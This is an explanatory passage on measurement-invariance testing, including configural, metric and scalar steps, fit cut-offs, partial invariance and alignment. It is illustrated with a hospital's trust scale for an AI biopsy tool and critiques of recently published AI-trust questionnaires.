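The hospital observes only each group's average item scores, not its trust or intercepts. If older patients average 0.4 points lower on an item with a loading of 0.8, their trust may be half a unit lower, or their trust may be the same and their intercept 0.4 lower. Because one item cannot distinguish these explanations, researchers use several items, assume that the intercepts are equal in both groups, and check whether a single difference in average trust explains the gaps on all the items.

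### The sequence of tests

In multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, researchers fit the model to both groups at once. At each step, they hold more of the model's parameters equal across the groups and check how much worse it fits.

| Test | Held equal in both groups | What the hospital can compare if the scale passes |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Nothing yet |
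| Metric | Also the loadings | How trust relates to other things, such as following the advice |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trust |
| Residual (or strict) | Also the variance of the errors | Average trust, with equally noisy items in both groups |

A scale fails the configural test if, for example, comfort and warmth form one factor for younger patients and two for older patients. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, criticises researchers for rarely testing this configural model properly. The later steps measure only how much the fit worsens from that model, so a wrong starting model can still pass them. A single factor with three items is especially hard to check, because three loadings can almost always reproduce three covariances exactly. The hospital therefore needs at least four comfort items to test them on their own.

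The metric test, which checks whether item loadings are equal across groups, matters when the hospital wants to know whether trust affects behaviour equally in both groups. If one item is only weakly related to trust among older patients, their scores may predict biopsies poorly because of that item. Equal loadings let the hospital compare regression slopes, such as the change in reliance for each extra unit of trust. Correlations are harder to compare because they also depend on how widely trust varies within each group.

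Comparing averages requires the scalar test. Researchers often skip the residual test because, as Leitgöb and colleagues explain, it does not directly affect comparisons of trust itself, but it still matters for raw scores. For example, if trust correlates with reliance at 0.6 in both groups, four items have an average loading of 0.7, and the error variance of each item is 0.6 for younger patients and 1.2 for older patients, the raw score will correlate with reliance at about 0.53 for younger patients and 0.47 for older patients. Trust would seem to matter less to older patients because their answers contain more random error.

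Fong, Chan and colleagues (2026) report a questionnaire that passed this test in *Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction*. They surveyed 1,800 adults in Hong Kong with ten items on the usefulness of AI, skill in using it and satisfaction with life. They compared the configural model directly with the scalar model, first for men and women and then for three age groups.

| Comparison | CFI, configural | CFI, scalar | RMSEA, configural | RMSEA, scalar | Rise in chi-square |
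|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 14.5 for 14 degrees of freedom (p = 0.41) |
| Age group | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 54.4 for 28 degrees of freedom (p = 0.002) |

The chi-square test rejected equal loadings and intercepts across age groups, but the other fit measures hardly changed, and Fong and colleagues accepted scalar invariance. That was reasonable with a sample of 1,800, since the chi-square test detects trivial differences in large samples.

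RMSEA even improved, although holding more of a model equal can never make it reproduce the ratings better. This happened because RMSEA spreads the misfit over all the degrees of freedom, and the 28 new ones added so little misfit each that the average fell. Beribisky and Hancock (2023), in *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models*, studied an alternative that applies the formula only to the added misfit and the added degrees of freedom. They found that this index becomes more sensitive than the simple change in RMSEA as the number of items grows. For the age groups in Hong Kong, the index is roughly 0.04, which is still mild.

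### What one faulty item does to the averages

The hospital's four comfort items might have these values:

| Item | Loading, both groups | Intercept, younger | Intercept, older |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would feel at ease following this tool's advice" | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| "I feel comfortable relying on this tool" | 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| "I feel reassured when this tool has checked me" | 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
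| "I feel relaxed while the tool scans my skin" | 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 4.35 | 4.20 |

The last item's intercept is 0.6 higher for younger patients, so a younger patient scores 0.6 points higher on that item than an older patient with the same trust, and 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15 points higher on the average of all four items. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, this false gap is 0.15 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.19 standard deviations. This ratio is Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

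A faulty item can make older patients appear to trust the tool 0.21 units less than younger patients when both groups trust it equally. Many published differences between groups are about that size. With 450 patients in each age group, this false gap would be statistically significant about 80 per cent of the time, and more often with a larger sample. The faulty item can also hide a real difference. If older patients trusted the tool 0.21 units more than younger patients, the two averages would be the same.

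### The usual cut-offs

Most researchers judge each step by changes in other fit measures rather than by chi-square. They reject the stricter model if CFI falls by more than 0.010 or RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed the CFI limit in 2002, after simulating ratings from two groups. Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, used further simulations to recommend limits for several measures, including the one for RMSEA. She found that SRMR responds more to unequal loadings than to unequal intercepts, so the limit on its rise is usually 0.030 for the metric test and 0.010 for the scalar test, as in *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*. That paper also notes that researchers have not agreed on the best measures or limits.

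These limits would easily flag the item about scanning. With two groups of equal size, CFI would fall by more than 0.10 at the scalar step, over ten times the limit. The limits work less well when the groups are small or differ in size.

When intercepts differ between two groups, the resulting misfit depends on the product of the groups' shares of the sample. That product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for equal groups and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for 900 younger and 100 older patients, so the same bias lowers CFI only about a third as much in the unequal sample. Suppose all four items have loadings of 0.7, and two have intercepts that are 0.2 higher for younger patients, which creates a false gap of 0.10 points. With equal groups, CFI would fall by about 0.018 and the scale would fail. With 900 and 100 patients, it would fall by about 0.006 and the scale would pass. Changes in fit were also smaller with unequal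 groups in Chen's simulations.

Small samples make changes in CFI noisy. With only 75 patients in each group, CFI would fall by more than 0.010 about 15 per cent of the time even if the four items worked identically in every group. The same noise would often hide a real bias.

Chen therefore recommended stricter limits for small and unequal groups, including an RMSEA rise of no more than 0.010 when the total sample is 300 or fewer. *Construction and Validation of the Implicit Theories of Sexual Offense Questionnaire* applied this RMSEA limit and a CFI limit of 0.005 because one of its groups had only 69 people. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, suggested a CFI limit of 0.002 at any sample size. But even with the 0.002 limit, simulations reviewed in *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*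 reliably detected only large differences with 400 people and needed about 800 to detect smaller ones.

A change in CFI also does not measure how much the bias alters people's scores. Khademi, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Appropriacy of CFI and TLI Cutoff Value in Multiple-Group CFA Test*, simulated a 40-question test in which a few biased questions made the scores of equally able people from two groups differ by half a mark. With 500 people per group and questions that allowed for guessing, CFI never fell by more than 0.003. Khademi and colleagues consider half a mark important because rounding can turn it into a full mark. That may be true in a pass-or-fail examination, but half a mark out of 40 would hardly affect a comparison of averages. The questions were also marked right or wrong, whereas trust items have several response options. The simulation is therefore better evidence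 against relying on CFI alone than for any particular new cutoff.

*Construct validation of HER-WELL* (2026) describes ways to replace fixed limits on overall fit with limits simulated for the specific model. The hospital could do the same for changes in fit. Using its own loadings and group sizes, it would simulate thousands of sets of ratings in which the items work identically for both groups, then see how far CFI falls by chance.

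Researchers should choose their rule for judging measurement invariance before they look at the results. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that researchers who reported fit measures such as CFI also tended to report higher levels of invariance. This may be because these measures tolerate trivial differences that would lead a chi-square test to reject invariance. But some researchers may also report whichever measure lets their scale pass.

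### Response styles and other biases shared by every item

The tests compare items with each other, so they cannot detect a bias that affects all items equally. The table shows what happens as more of the four comfort items have an intercept 0.6 higher for younger patients, with loadings of 0.7 and equal groups.

| Faulty items | False gap in average score | Approximate fall in CFI |
|---|---|---|
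| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0 |

With four faulty items, the false gap between groups is largest, yet the scale passes the test perfectly because a real difference in trust would produce the same ratings. Chen also found that when every faulty item is biased in the same direction, the change in fit does not grow steadily with the proportion of faulty items.

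Response styles, such as agreeing with everything or avoiding the ends of the scale, can bias every item similarly. A habit of agreeing raises all of a group's intercepts together. If older patients avoid the ends, all their loadings shrink in the same proportion. Older patients then wrongly appear to differ less from each other in trust, and the scale passes the metric test.

Including both positive and negative statements in a scale helps reveal a habit of agreeing. Suppose younger patients add 0.3 points to every answer on a scale with two statements of each kind. After the hospital reverses the negative items, the habit raises two ratings by 0.3 and lowers two by 0.3. The average is then correct, and the scalar test detects the problem because the positive items overstate younger patients' trust while the negative items understate it. However, negative wording can create a separate factor,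 as it may have done in the Trust in Automation Scale. Pairs of opposite adjectives avoid the habit of agreeing, but people may still favor the ends or the middle of the scale.

The hospital could also add a few questions about unrelated matters, such as the parking and the signs in the building. If older patients rarely tick 6 or 7 on those either, it should suspect a response style. This check works only if the two age groups have similar opinions of the parking and signs.

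### When a scale fails

The simplest response is to drop the faulty item, but it may be the only one that covers an important part of the component, or dropping it may leave too few items.

Researchers can instead keep the item but let its intercept, or its loading, differ between groups. They call this partial invariance. For the hospital's patients, the observed gaps between the age groups might look like this:

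| Item | Younger average | Older average | Gap | Gap if trust differs by 0.36 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At ease | 4.20 | 3.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Comfortable | 4.40 | 4.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reassured | 4.00 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Relaxed | 4.80 | 3.99 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

A trust difference of about 0.36 units fully explains the first three gaps but leaves 0.6 points of the last one unexplained. Those 0.6 points are the difference in that item's intercept. Trust therefore accounts for 0.25 points of the 0.40-point gap in average scores, and the faulty item accounts for the other 0.15. Older patients do have less affective trust, but the raw averages overstated the difference by more than half.

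The main argument for partial invariance is that full invariance rarely holds in survey research, so insisting on it would rule out most comparisons. In 1989 Barbara Byrne and colleagues proposed that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare groups. Later simulations by Artur Pokropek and colleagues supported this under many conditions, including some in which most of the items worked differently across groups. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of published tests.

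However, Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient. Researchers running the simulations also know which items work the same way across groups, whereas the hospital has to guess. Researchers usually free whichever item improves the fit most, then check again, and some of the items they free will differ only by chance.

Freeing many items also makes the comparison depend on the few that stay constrained. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* let the intercepts of all but two autonomy items differ between parents and adolescents. The estimated difference in autonomy support then depends on the assumption that those two items were unbiased, and the other items give little reason to believe that. Partial invariance also corrects only the estimate of the factor. If the hospital's managers keep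 comparing simple averages of the four items, those averages are as biased as before.

For the biopsy tool, partial invariance is defensible if one of the four items fails and interviews suggest a reason, such as older patients' stiff shoulders. The hospital should report the gap between groups with and without the correction. If three items fail, the hospital has no good grounds for deciding which item is sound.

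#### Testing items one at a time

Researchers say that an item shows differential item functioning when people with the same trust but from different groups tend to rate it differently. They can look for this by adding a direct effect of group membership to the model for one item:

rating = intercept + loading × trust + direct effect × group + error

Here "group" is 0 for younger patients and 1 for older ones. Its direct effect on the item about scanning is −0.6. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend this approach for smaller samples because researchers estimate one set of loadings instead of a set for each group. The basic version therefore cannot detect unequal loadings, although researchers can add a term that lets the effect of trust differ by group. Related methods let them keep age as a number of years, so the hospital does not have to choose a cutoff between younger and older patients.

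Testing items separately has two problems. If the hospital tests ten sound items at the usual 5 per cent level, it has about a 40 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. It also has to assume that some items are sound to test the others, and that assumption may be wrong. Suppose the two age groups have equal trust, but the hospital picks the faulty item about scanning as its reference. It would conclude that older patients' trust is one unit lower (0.6 points ÷ a loading of 0.6), and that the other three items are biased in older patients' favour by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 points. This explanation fits the ratings as well as the true one, and the only reason to prefer the true one is that one faulty item is more plausible than three.

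#### Alignment for many groups

A researcher comparing two age groups can decide item by item which loadings and intercepts to let differ, but this becomes slow and arbitrary with twelve clinics, which form 66 pairs. Alignment, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, replaces these separate decisions with a single procedure. Researchers first fit the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. The software then estimates each group's average trust and spread of trust so that as many loadings and intercepts as possible nearly match across groups, while a few may differ widely.

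Alignment minimises a penalty that is roughly the sum of the square roots of the differences between groups, with larger groups counting for more. In the example with equal trust, the penalty is √0.6 = 0.77 if the item about scanning is treated as faulty and √0.8 + √0.7 + √0.7 = 2.57 if the other three are, so alignment gives the correct explanation. It would give the same explanation, with only one faulty item, even if the other three were really the faulty ones.

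As a rule of thumb, Leitgöb and colleagues expect alignment to work when fewer than 20 per cent of the loadings and intercepts differ and the differences are spread across the groups. It can work when more of them differ if the true pattern of differences is also the simplest one. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* applied alignment to a depression questionnaire for groups defined by several characteristics at once. The hospital could use alignment in the same way for combinations of age, gender and language.

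If every item differs slightly between groups, researchers can also assume that the differences are small instead of zero. In this Bayesian approach, they typically specify in advance that differences in loadings and intercepts have a mean of zero and a variance of about 0.01, which puts 95 per cent of them within 0.2 of zero. The approach works best when small differences cancel out, but a large difference on one item would distort the estimates for the others.

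#### Declining to compare averages

If no set of items works alike in both groups, the hospital should say so and not publish a difference in average trust between them. If the loadings are equal, it can still report whether trust relates to following the advice in the same way in each group. It can also test whether older patients' trust rose after the clinic began explaining the tool, if the items kept the same meaning for them over time. Publishing each item's average for each group would show readers which items the groups answer differently, but not why.

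### Preparing the comparison

The hospital can avoid much of this trouble by preparing both groups' questionnaires and samples together. The groups should be about the same size. To detect modest biases, 800 people in each group is a better target than the 500 suggested by a rule of thumb for fitting the model. A hospital with only 100 older patients can still describe their answers, but if the scale passed the test, that would be weak evidence that it works the same way for them.

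#### Translation

The usual method is back-translation, in which one person translates the items, another translates them back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) used it in *GAAIS-J* to adapt a questionnaire on general attitudes to AI for Japan. Two people translated the items independently, the team merged their versions, a bilingual speaker translated the result back into English, and the team discussed the discrepancies. One item, "Organizations use AI unethically", still worked poorly, with a loading of only 0.17, perhaps because Japanese respondents were thinking about their trust in institutions rather than about AI.

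Yamaguchi and colleagues dropped the item, found the same two factors as in the English version, and concluded that the scale supports international comparisons. But they did not fit a multigroup model, and finding the same factors is at most evidence of configural invariance. Researchers cannot yet use the scale to compare average attitudes in Japan and Britain.

Back-translation also misses ambiguity. The Spanish word "seguro" can mean "safe", "secure" or "sure". If a translator uses it for "I feel secure about relying on this tool", the back-translation may match the original even though some patients read the Spanish as "I feel certain". Leitgöb and colleagues prefer TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretest and documentation). Two translators work separately, then review each item with experts on the subject and on questionnaires. An adjudicator makes the final decisions, and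 the team tests the result on patients. The team also records the reasons for its decisions, which can later help explain why an item failed.

#### Interviews and the way people answer

In cognitive interviews, questions such as "Why did you choose 'agree'?" can reveal misunderstandings that respondents do not notice. Each round usually needs only five to 15 people, but comparing groups takes more, perhaps 20 in each. Researchers can also put such questions in an online survey, which reaches hundreds of people but does not allow follow-up questions.

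In 2017 Katharina Meitinger combined an online survey that collected written answers with invariance tests in five countries. Questions about national pride had equal loadings across the countries but unequal intercepts. The written answers suggested that this was because respondents understood the questions differently. When asked about pride in their country's social security system, many Mexicans had thought of public safety and mentioned violence.

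Both groups should also answer the questionnaire in the same format. In experiments, questionnaires that people filled in alone did not give comparable answers to those that an interviewer read out, even when the wording was the same. If nurses read the items aloud to older patients while younger patients use a tablet, politeness towards the nurse will look like an age difference in trust. Changing the number of response options also broke invariance. Phones, tablets and computers gave comparable answers when respondents clicked buttons, but not when they marked a point along a line.

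#### Recruitment and experience with the system

Even if a scale works the same way in every group, comparisons between groups will be misleading if the hospital recruits different kinds of people. Fong and colleagues surveyed people in randomly chosen Hong Kong households online, by phone and in person. On a ten-point scale, adults under 40 rated the usefulness of AI at 6.40 on average, and those aged 65 or over rated it at 4.19. Yamaguchi and colleagues surveyed an online panel and found almost no correlation between age and positive attitudes to AI (−0.01). The countries and the items also differed, so recruitment may not explain the difference in results. But older people who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, and a panel would then hide an age gap that exists in the population.

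The hospital's safest plan is to invite every patient who has a skin check during the same months and record who refuses. If older patients refuse more often, those who take part may be unusually trusting.

The groups also need similar experience of the system. In Hong Kong, 85.5 per cent of the older adults had not used generative AI in the past year, compared with 46.4 per cent of adults under 40. Statements about "AI" in general passed the invariance tests across both groups, but most of the older adults were rating something they had used little or not at all.

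If the hospital measures trust straight after the appointment, every patient will have encountered the biopsy tool at least once. It can then compare older and younger patients who have had the same number of scans. It should also check how often the tool was right for each age group. If the tool makes more mistakes on older skin, older patients may be right to trust it less, and reassuring them would be the wrong response.

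## What the group tests of AI trust scales have found

None of five recent questionnaires on trust in chatbots, or in AI generally, has passed the test the hospital needs, which is equal intercepts across age groups. The hospital could avoid much of this testing if it could borrow a scale that already works alike for younger and older people. Four of the five research teams tested whether their questionnaire works alike for men and women, and only one of them had good grounds for comparing the two groups' average trust.

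### Men and women

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest gender test in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. Their Human-AI Trust Scale has 22 statements and four components: affective trust, competence trust (their name for cognitive trust), perceived risk, and a joint component for benevolence and integrity. They surveyed 1,546 adults in China and the United States to identify the factors, and another 1,426 to confirm them. In the second sample, they held first loadings, then intercepts, then error variances equal for men and women. At each step, CFI changed by less than 0.005 and RMSEA by less than 0.002, well inside the usual limits. This justified comparing average trust, and they found no significant difference between men and women.

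The mix of countries could have affected this finding. Women made up 68 per cent of the Chinese sample and 52 per cent of the American one. If the comparison pooled the two countries, about 56 per cent of the women were Chinese, compared with 39 per cent of the men. Because the Chinese respondents trusted AI more, pooling would raise the women's average relative to the men's, and could hide slightly lower trust among women within each country.

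Üstün, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI*, compared men and women without the test that such a comparison needs. They wrote a 21-item scale for distance learners at Anadolu University in Türkiye, identifying five factors in a sample of 412 students and confirming them in another 307. The factors are fairness, benefit and usability, trust, ethics and data privacy, and how humanlike the AI seems. The scale barely measures affective trust. Only eight of the 13 experts who reviewed the items rated "I feel a sense of attachment to AI" as essential, so the researchers dropped it. The closest remaining item is "I enjoy using AI", which belongs to the benefit and usability factor.

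Holding the factor loadings equal for men and women did not significantly worsen the model's fit. CFI stayed at 0.944, and chi-square rose by 14.6 for 16 constraints (p = 0.56). The researchers then held the factors' variances and covariances equal, and then the error variances. The last step failed the chi-square test and lowered CFI by 0.010, so they did not claim strict invariance. They never held the intercepts equal, but they still compared men's and women's total scores in a further sample of 118 students. Men averaged 66.95 and women 67.38, out of a possible range of 21 to 105, and the researchers concluded that the scale is free from gender bias.

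Neither equal loadings nor similar averages justify that conclusion, because unequal intercepts can hide a real difference. The comparison also included only 46 men and 72 women. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from women scoring about 5.6 points higher to men scoring 4.7 points higher, so the data are compatible with a gap of a third of a standard deviation in either direction.

The degrees of freedom do not match the scale either. The confirmatory model has 176, so a two-group version should have 352, but the invariance table starts from 916. The constraints added at each step (16, 15 and 24) are right for the 21-item model, which makes the starting figure odder. The article is an unedited accepted manuscript, so anyone citing the test should check the final version.

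The third gender test concerns a scale made entirely of affective items. For *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)*, Briones-Llamoctanta, Garnique Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) gave 24 statements to 605 students at one Peruvian university, 380 of them men. They define emotional trust as the degree to which a person believes an AI understands, validates and responds to their feelings. A patient could reject that belief completely and still feel quite at ease with an AI biopsy tool. This kind of trust may also have been far from many of the students' experience, since 345 of them used AI mainly for their studies and only 78 mainly for emotional support.

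The scale is supposed to have four components: perceived authenticity (the AI seems sincere), emotional validation (it seems to accept the user's feelings), affective recognition (it seems to detect them) and symbolic bonding (the user feels tied to it). The number of factors kept changing during the analysis:

- Parallel analysis of 250 students' ratings supported two factors.
- The researchers fitted three in the exploratory analysis, where recognition and bonding merged into one.
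- They then tested the original four on the other 355 students.

Two factors may be too few, because parallel analysis often misses closely related factors in a sample of 250. The case for merging recognition and bonding is much stronger. Scores on the two correlate at 0.897, and each has an alpha of 0.936, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.897 ÷ 0.936 = 0.96. Their HTMT, a similar ratio computed from the items, is 0.951, which is just over the researchers' limit of 0.95, although they state that every value is below it. They compared the four-factor model with a one-factor model, which fitted much worse, but not with the three-factor model that their exploratory analysis had produced.

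They tested the four-factor version across men and women. Because they treated the ratings as ordered categories, they held thresholds equal in the last step instead of intercepts. A threshold is the level of underlying trust at which a respondent moves from one answer to the next, for example from 3 to 4.

| Held equal for men and women | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Only which items belong to which factor | 0.967 | 0.114 |
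| Also the loadings | 0.968 | 0.110 |
| Also the thresholds | 0.974 | 0.094 |

The scale passed the last step of the invariance test by the rule Briones-Llamoctanta and colleagues adopted. They call the result partial scalar invariance because RMSEA changed by 0.016 and the limit is 0.015, but the limit applies to a rise in RMSEA, which signals worse fit, and here RMSEA fell. Partial invariance also usually means letting some items differ between the groups, which they did not do.

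They were still right to be cautious, though for a different reason. They describe the starting model's fit as good, but its RMSEA is 0.114, almost twice the usual upper limit of 0.06, and a scale with the wrong structure can still pass the later steps.

The improvement in fit is also too large to be real. Each added equality constraint can lower chi-square minus the degrees of freedom by at most 1, so the roughly 90 constraints that separate the three models could lower it by at most about 90. The printed RMSEA values imply a fall of roughly 380 to 770, depending on whether the software adjusts for having two groups. This is probably because the categorical method rescales chi-square separately for each model, which makes the difference in fit between models hard to interpret. Software can run a corrected difference test for such models, but the article does not report one. The researchers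 did not compare men's and women's averages, and these results would be a poor basis for doing so.

### China and the United States

The Human-AI Trust Scale is the only one of the five whose developers tested whether intercepts were equal between countries. Loadings were equal for Chinese and American respondents, but Sun and colleagues had to let some intercepts and error variances differ. They conclude that the scale "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups". This is right for gender, but for country they established only partial invariance, so average trust can be compared only in a model that still lets those intercepts and error variances differ. A supplement identifies the affected items, which readers need to know to judge whether each component has enough unaffected items left.

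The two samples also differed in ways that no invariance test can repair.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average age, first survey | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Average age, second survey | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Importance of generative AI in daily life, first survey | 5.58 | 2.94 |
| Importance of generative AI in daily life, second survey | 5.77 | 4.87 |
| Frequency of use, second survey | 3.98 | 4.74 |

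The American respondents were older than the Chinese respondents and thought AI less important, yet in the second survey they reported using it more often. The American rating of AI's importance rose by almost two points between the surveys, which took place within six months, while the Chinese rating barely moved. The second American sample was therefore probably a different kind of group from the first. The researchers recruited through one online panel in China and another in the United States, and respondents may well have had different chatbots in mind.

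Ratings of AI's importance correlated with trust at 0.59. In the second survey, the two countries' importance ratings differ by about 0.66 standard deviations, which would correspond to a trust gap of roughly 0.59 × 0.66 = 0.39 standard deviations. An unadjusted comparison of average trust could therefore show a "cultural" difference that mostly reflects how important AI is in respondents' lives.

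Sun and colleagues used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores, instead of comparing averages. They then tested which characteristics predicted membership of each of the six groups. Just over half the respondents (53.7 per cent) had high trust of every kind and saw little risk. Another 6 per cent, the "Rational Trusters", had confidence in the AI's competence but little affective trust. Compared with Chinese respondents, Americans had about half the odds of being in the high-trust group rather than the moderate reference group (an odds ratio of 0.49). The model also included age, education and the importance of AI, so these do not easily explain the gap.

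Items that work differently in the two countries may have affected which trust profile people were assigned to. The reported number of estimated quantities, 33, matches a six-profile model of four scores (24 averages, four variances and five profile sizes), so the analysis used one score per component for each person. If these scores were plain averages, they included the faulty items without correction. For example, if Americans are less willing than Chinese respondents with the same affective trust to agree that "AI is my close friend", some Americans would be classed as Rational Trusters because of how they answer that one item.

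The direction of several results is also unclear. The odds ratio for Americans is 6.88 for the Rational Trusters, 5.11 for a group of uncertain distrusters and 3.78 for people who combine high trust with high perceived risk. Odds ratios above 1 should mean that Americans were more likely to be in these groups, but the accompanying text describes them as less likely. The general discussion matches the odds ratios, but the list of variables codes China as 1 and the United States as 0, which would reverse all three results. The discussion's version is the most coherent, but it needs checking against the data before anyone relies on it.

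Affective and competence trust were easier to tell apart here (HTMT = 0.56) than in Shang and colleagues' scale. This may be partly because the affective statements describe friendship and closeness, including "I feel that the AI is a part of me", and people can find a chatbot competent without feeling close to it. The benevolence and integrity statements have a similar tone. They cover, for instance, whether the AI would keep the respondent's confidences, which makes little sense for a tool that scans moles.

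### Paths to trust by age, education and region

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of group than the other studies, but it answers a different question. The researchers surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who had used chatbots to manage stress, process emotions or reflect on their lives. They measured trust as a single factor, along with perceived privacy, personalisation, humanlikeness, bias, benefits and frequency of use. They estimated how strongly these variables were associated with one another and compared the estimates across groups.

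Invariance tests concern the equation that links trust to ratings. Amat-Lefort and colleagues tested only the loadings in that equation, and then compared the paths in a second one:

trust = constant + path × perceived privacy + other influences + error

Each extra point of perceived privacy was associated with 0.52 more points of trust among women and 0.37 among men. Women's trust therefore varies more with perceived privacy, but women don't necessarily trust chatbots less, because average trust also depends on the regression constant and on how private each group thinks its chats are. Similarly, an accuracy record might raise older patients' trust in the biopsy tool twice as much as younger patients', whichever group trusted the tool more at first.

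Comparing paths across groups requires equal loadings. The researchers' chi-square test found no significant difference in loadings by gender (p = 0.67), age (0.35), region (0.29), social status (0.62) or education (0.21). With 1,343 people, the test is sensitive to small differences, so comparing the paths was legitimate. The researchers also suggest that sensitivity to privacy explains why women report lower trust in AI in other research. Supporting this would require comparing group averages, but they had not tested whether the intercepts were equal, which that comparison requires.

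The starting model fitted least well for the three regions, with a CFI of 0.888, below the lenient standard of 0.90 that the researchers apply elsewhere. The model's RMSEA of 0.035 looks excellent, but the same model had an RMSEA of 0.051 in the undivided sample, and splitting people into regions should not improve the fit. The software probably left out the usual adjustment for the number of groups, which would multiply 0.035 by √3 and give 0.061. The figures reported for the earlier confirmatory analysis are also inconsistent. The researchers describe it as a test on 672 people held back from the exploratory analysis, but its chi-square and RMSEA imply a sample of about 1,350, so it seems to have included the exploratory half.

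The gender result may be reversed. One table lists 660 men and 681 women, but the table that defines the groups for the comparison lists 681 men and 660 women. If the labels were switched in the analysis, men's trust depends more on privacy than women's does.

Among people aged 45 or over, and among those without a degree, trust did not significantly predict how often they used a chatbot for support, while perceived benefits predicted it strongly. The published path coefficients and their sums suggest a more modest interpretation than the claim that trust plays no part in these groups' chatbot use.

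| Group | Trust to use | Benefits to use | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.15 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Aged 45 or over | 0.17 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| No degree | 0.08 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Undergraduate degree | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| Postgraduate or professional degree | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| UK and US | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Italy and Spain | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
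| France, Germany and the Netherlands | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.17 |

The sum of the paths from trust and perceived benefits varies only between 0.98 and 1.34 across groups, while the path from trust alone varies from 0.08 to 0.71. Trust and perceived benefits have an HTMT of 0.80, so people who score high on one mostly score high on the other. The model has to split their joint contribution between them, and with only a few hundred people in a group, that split is unstable. The groups may really differ, but a trust path near zero may also mean that the model assigned most of the joint contribution to perceived benefits.

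The researchers compared the ten paths in their model between two genders and between three groups on each of the other four characteristics, a total of 130 pairwise tests. About six or seven of these would reach significance by chance if no real differences existed. Overall tests supported differences by gender, age, region and education, which is better evidence than a difference on any single path. For social status, where respondents placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, the overall test was not significant (p = 0.08), and the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

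Regional differences could also come from who took part. In the UK, 59 per cent of valid respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 20 per cent in France, so the French users are less typical of their country than the British users are of theirs. Of the British users, 68 per cent were under 35 and almost a quarter had a doctorate. Greater warmth toward humanlike chatbots in the UK and US might therefore reflect age and education as much as culture.

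### Groups that the tests leave out

Lai and colleagues did not run group tests on their ten-item Chinese scale and leave this to future work. Their 934 respondents came from 30 provincial-level regions, but the median age was 27 and two-thirds had a bachelor's degree, so they would have had few older or less educated people to compare. They report that higher trust scores went with more frequent AI use and, much more strongly, with higher self-rated AI literacy, after adjusting for age, gender and education. This adjustment removes a constant shift in one age group's ratings, but it doesn't correct for items that are more closely related to trust in one group than in another.

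The scale's conditional statements, which describe what would raise a person's trust, would complicate any group comparison. They make up one of its three subscales, and the overall score weights all three equally. An older patient who scored 2 on competence, 2 on warmth and 5 on the conditional statements would get an overall trust score of 3. So would a younger patient who scored 4, 3 and 2, though the older patient mainly wants more evidence. The published associations are consistent with this concern. With the other two subscales held constant, people who scored higher on the conditional statements used AI less often and for fewer purposes.

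Age is the largest gap for the hospital. Only Amat-Lefort and colleagues tested items by age, and only for equal loadings. More than half of their oldest group was between 45 and 54, and just 71 of the 1,343 respondents were 65 or over. Sun and colleagues looked for topics that earlier scales had missed, using two small focus groups and twelve interviews with people averaging 26 years old, so worries particular to older people may be missing from the item pool. Üstün and colleagues had the best sample for an age test, since 147 of the 307 students in their confirmatory sample were in age bands starting at 43 or above, but they tested only gender.

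No group test has separated the effect of language from that of country. Sun and colleagues compared Chinese speakers in China with English speakers in the United States, so a badly translated item would be indistinguishable from a cultural difference in their results. Amat-Lefort and colleagues used machine translation into five languages, had native speakers correct the translations, and grouped the results by region. An item mistranslated only into Dutch would affect about a third of the respondents in its region and could go unnoticed. The evidence for the hospital's Spanish-speaking patients has a similar gap, because the Peruvian scale is for Spanish speakers but nobody has compared their answers with those of English speakers.

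None of the five teams compared groups by race, disability or profession, or compared frequent users of AI with people who have hardly used it. Race matters for the biopsy tool because its accuracy may vary with skin colour, and the hospital would need to know whether lower ratings from some patients reflect their experience of the tool or a different reading of the items. Profession matters if the hospital also wants to compare dermatologists with nurses, because the two groups may expect different things of a "reliable" tool. Amat-Lefort and colleagues had only two respondents who were neither men nor women, too few for comparison.

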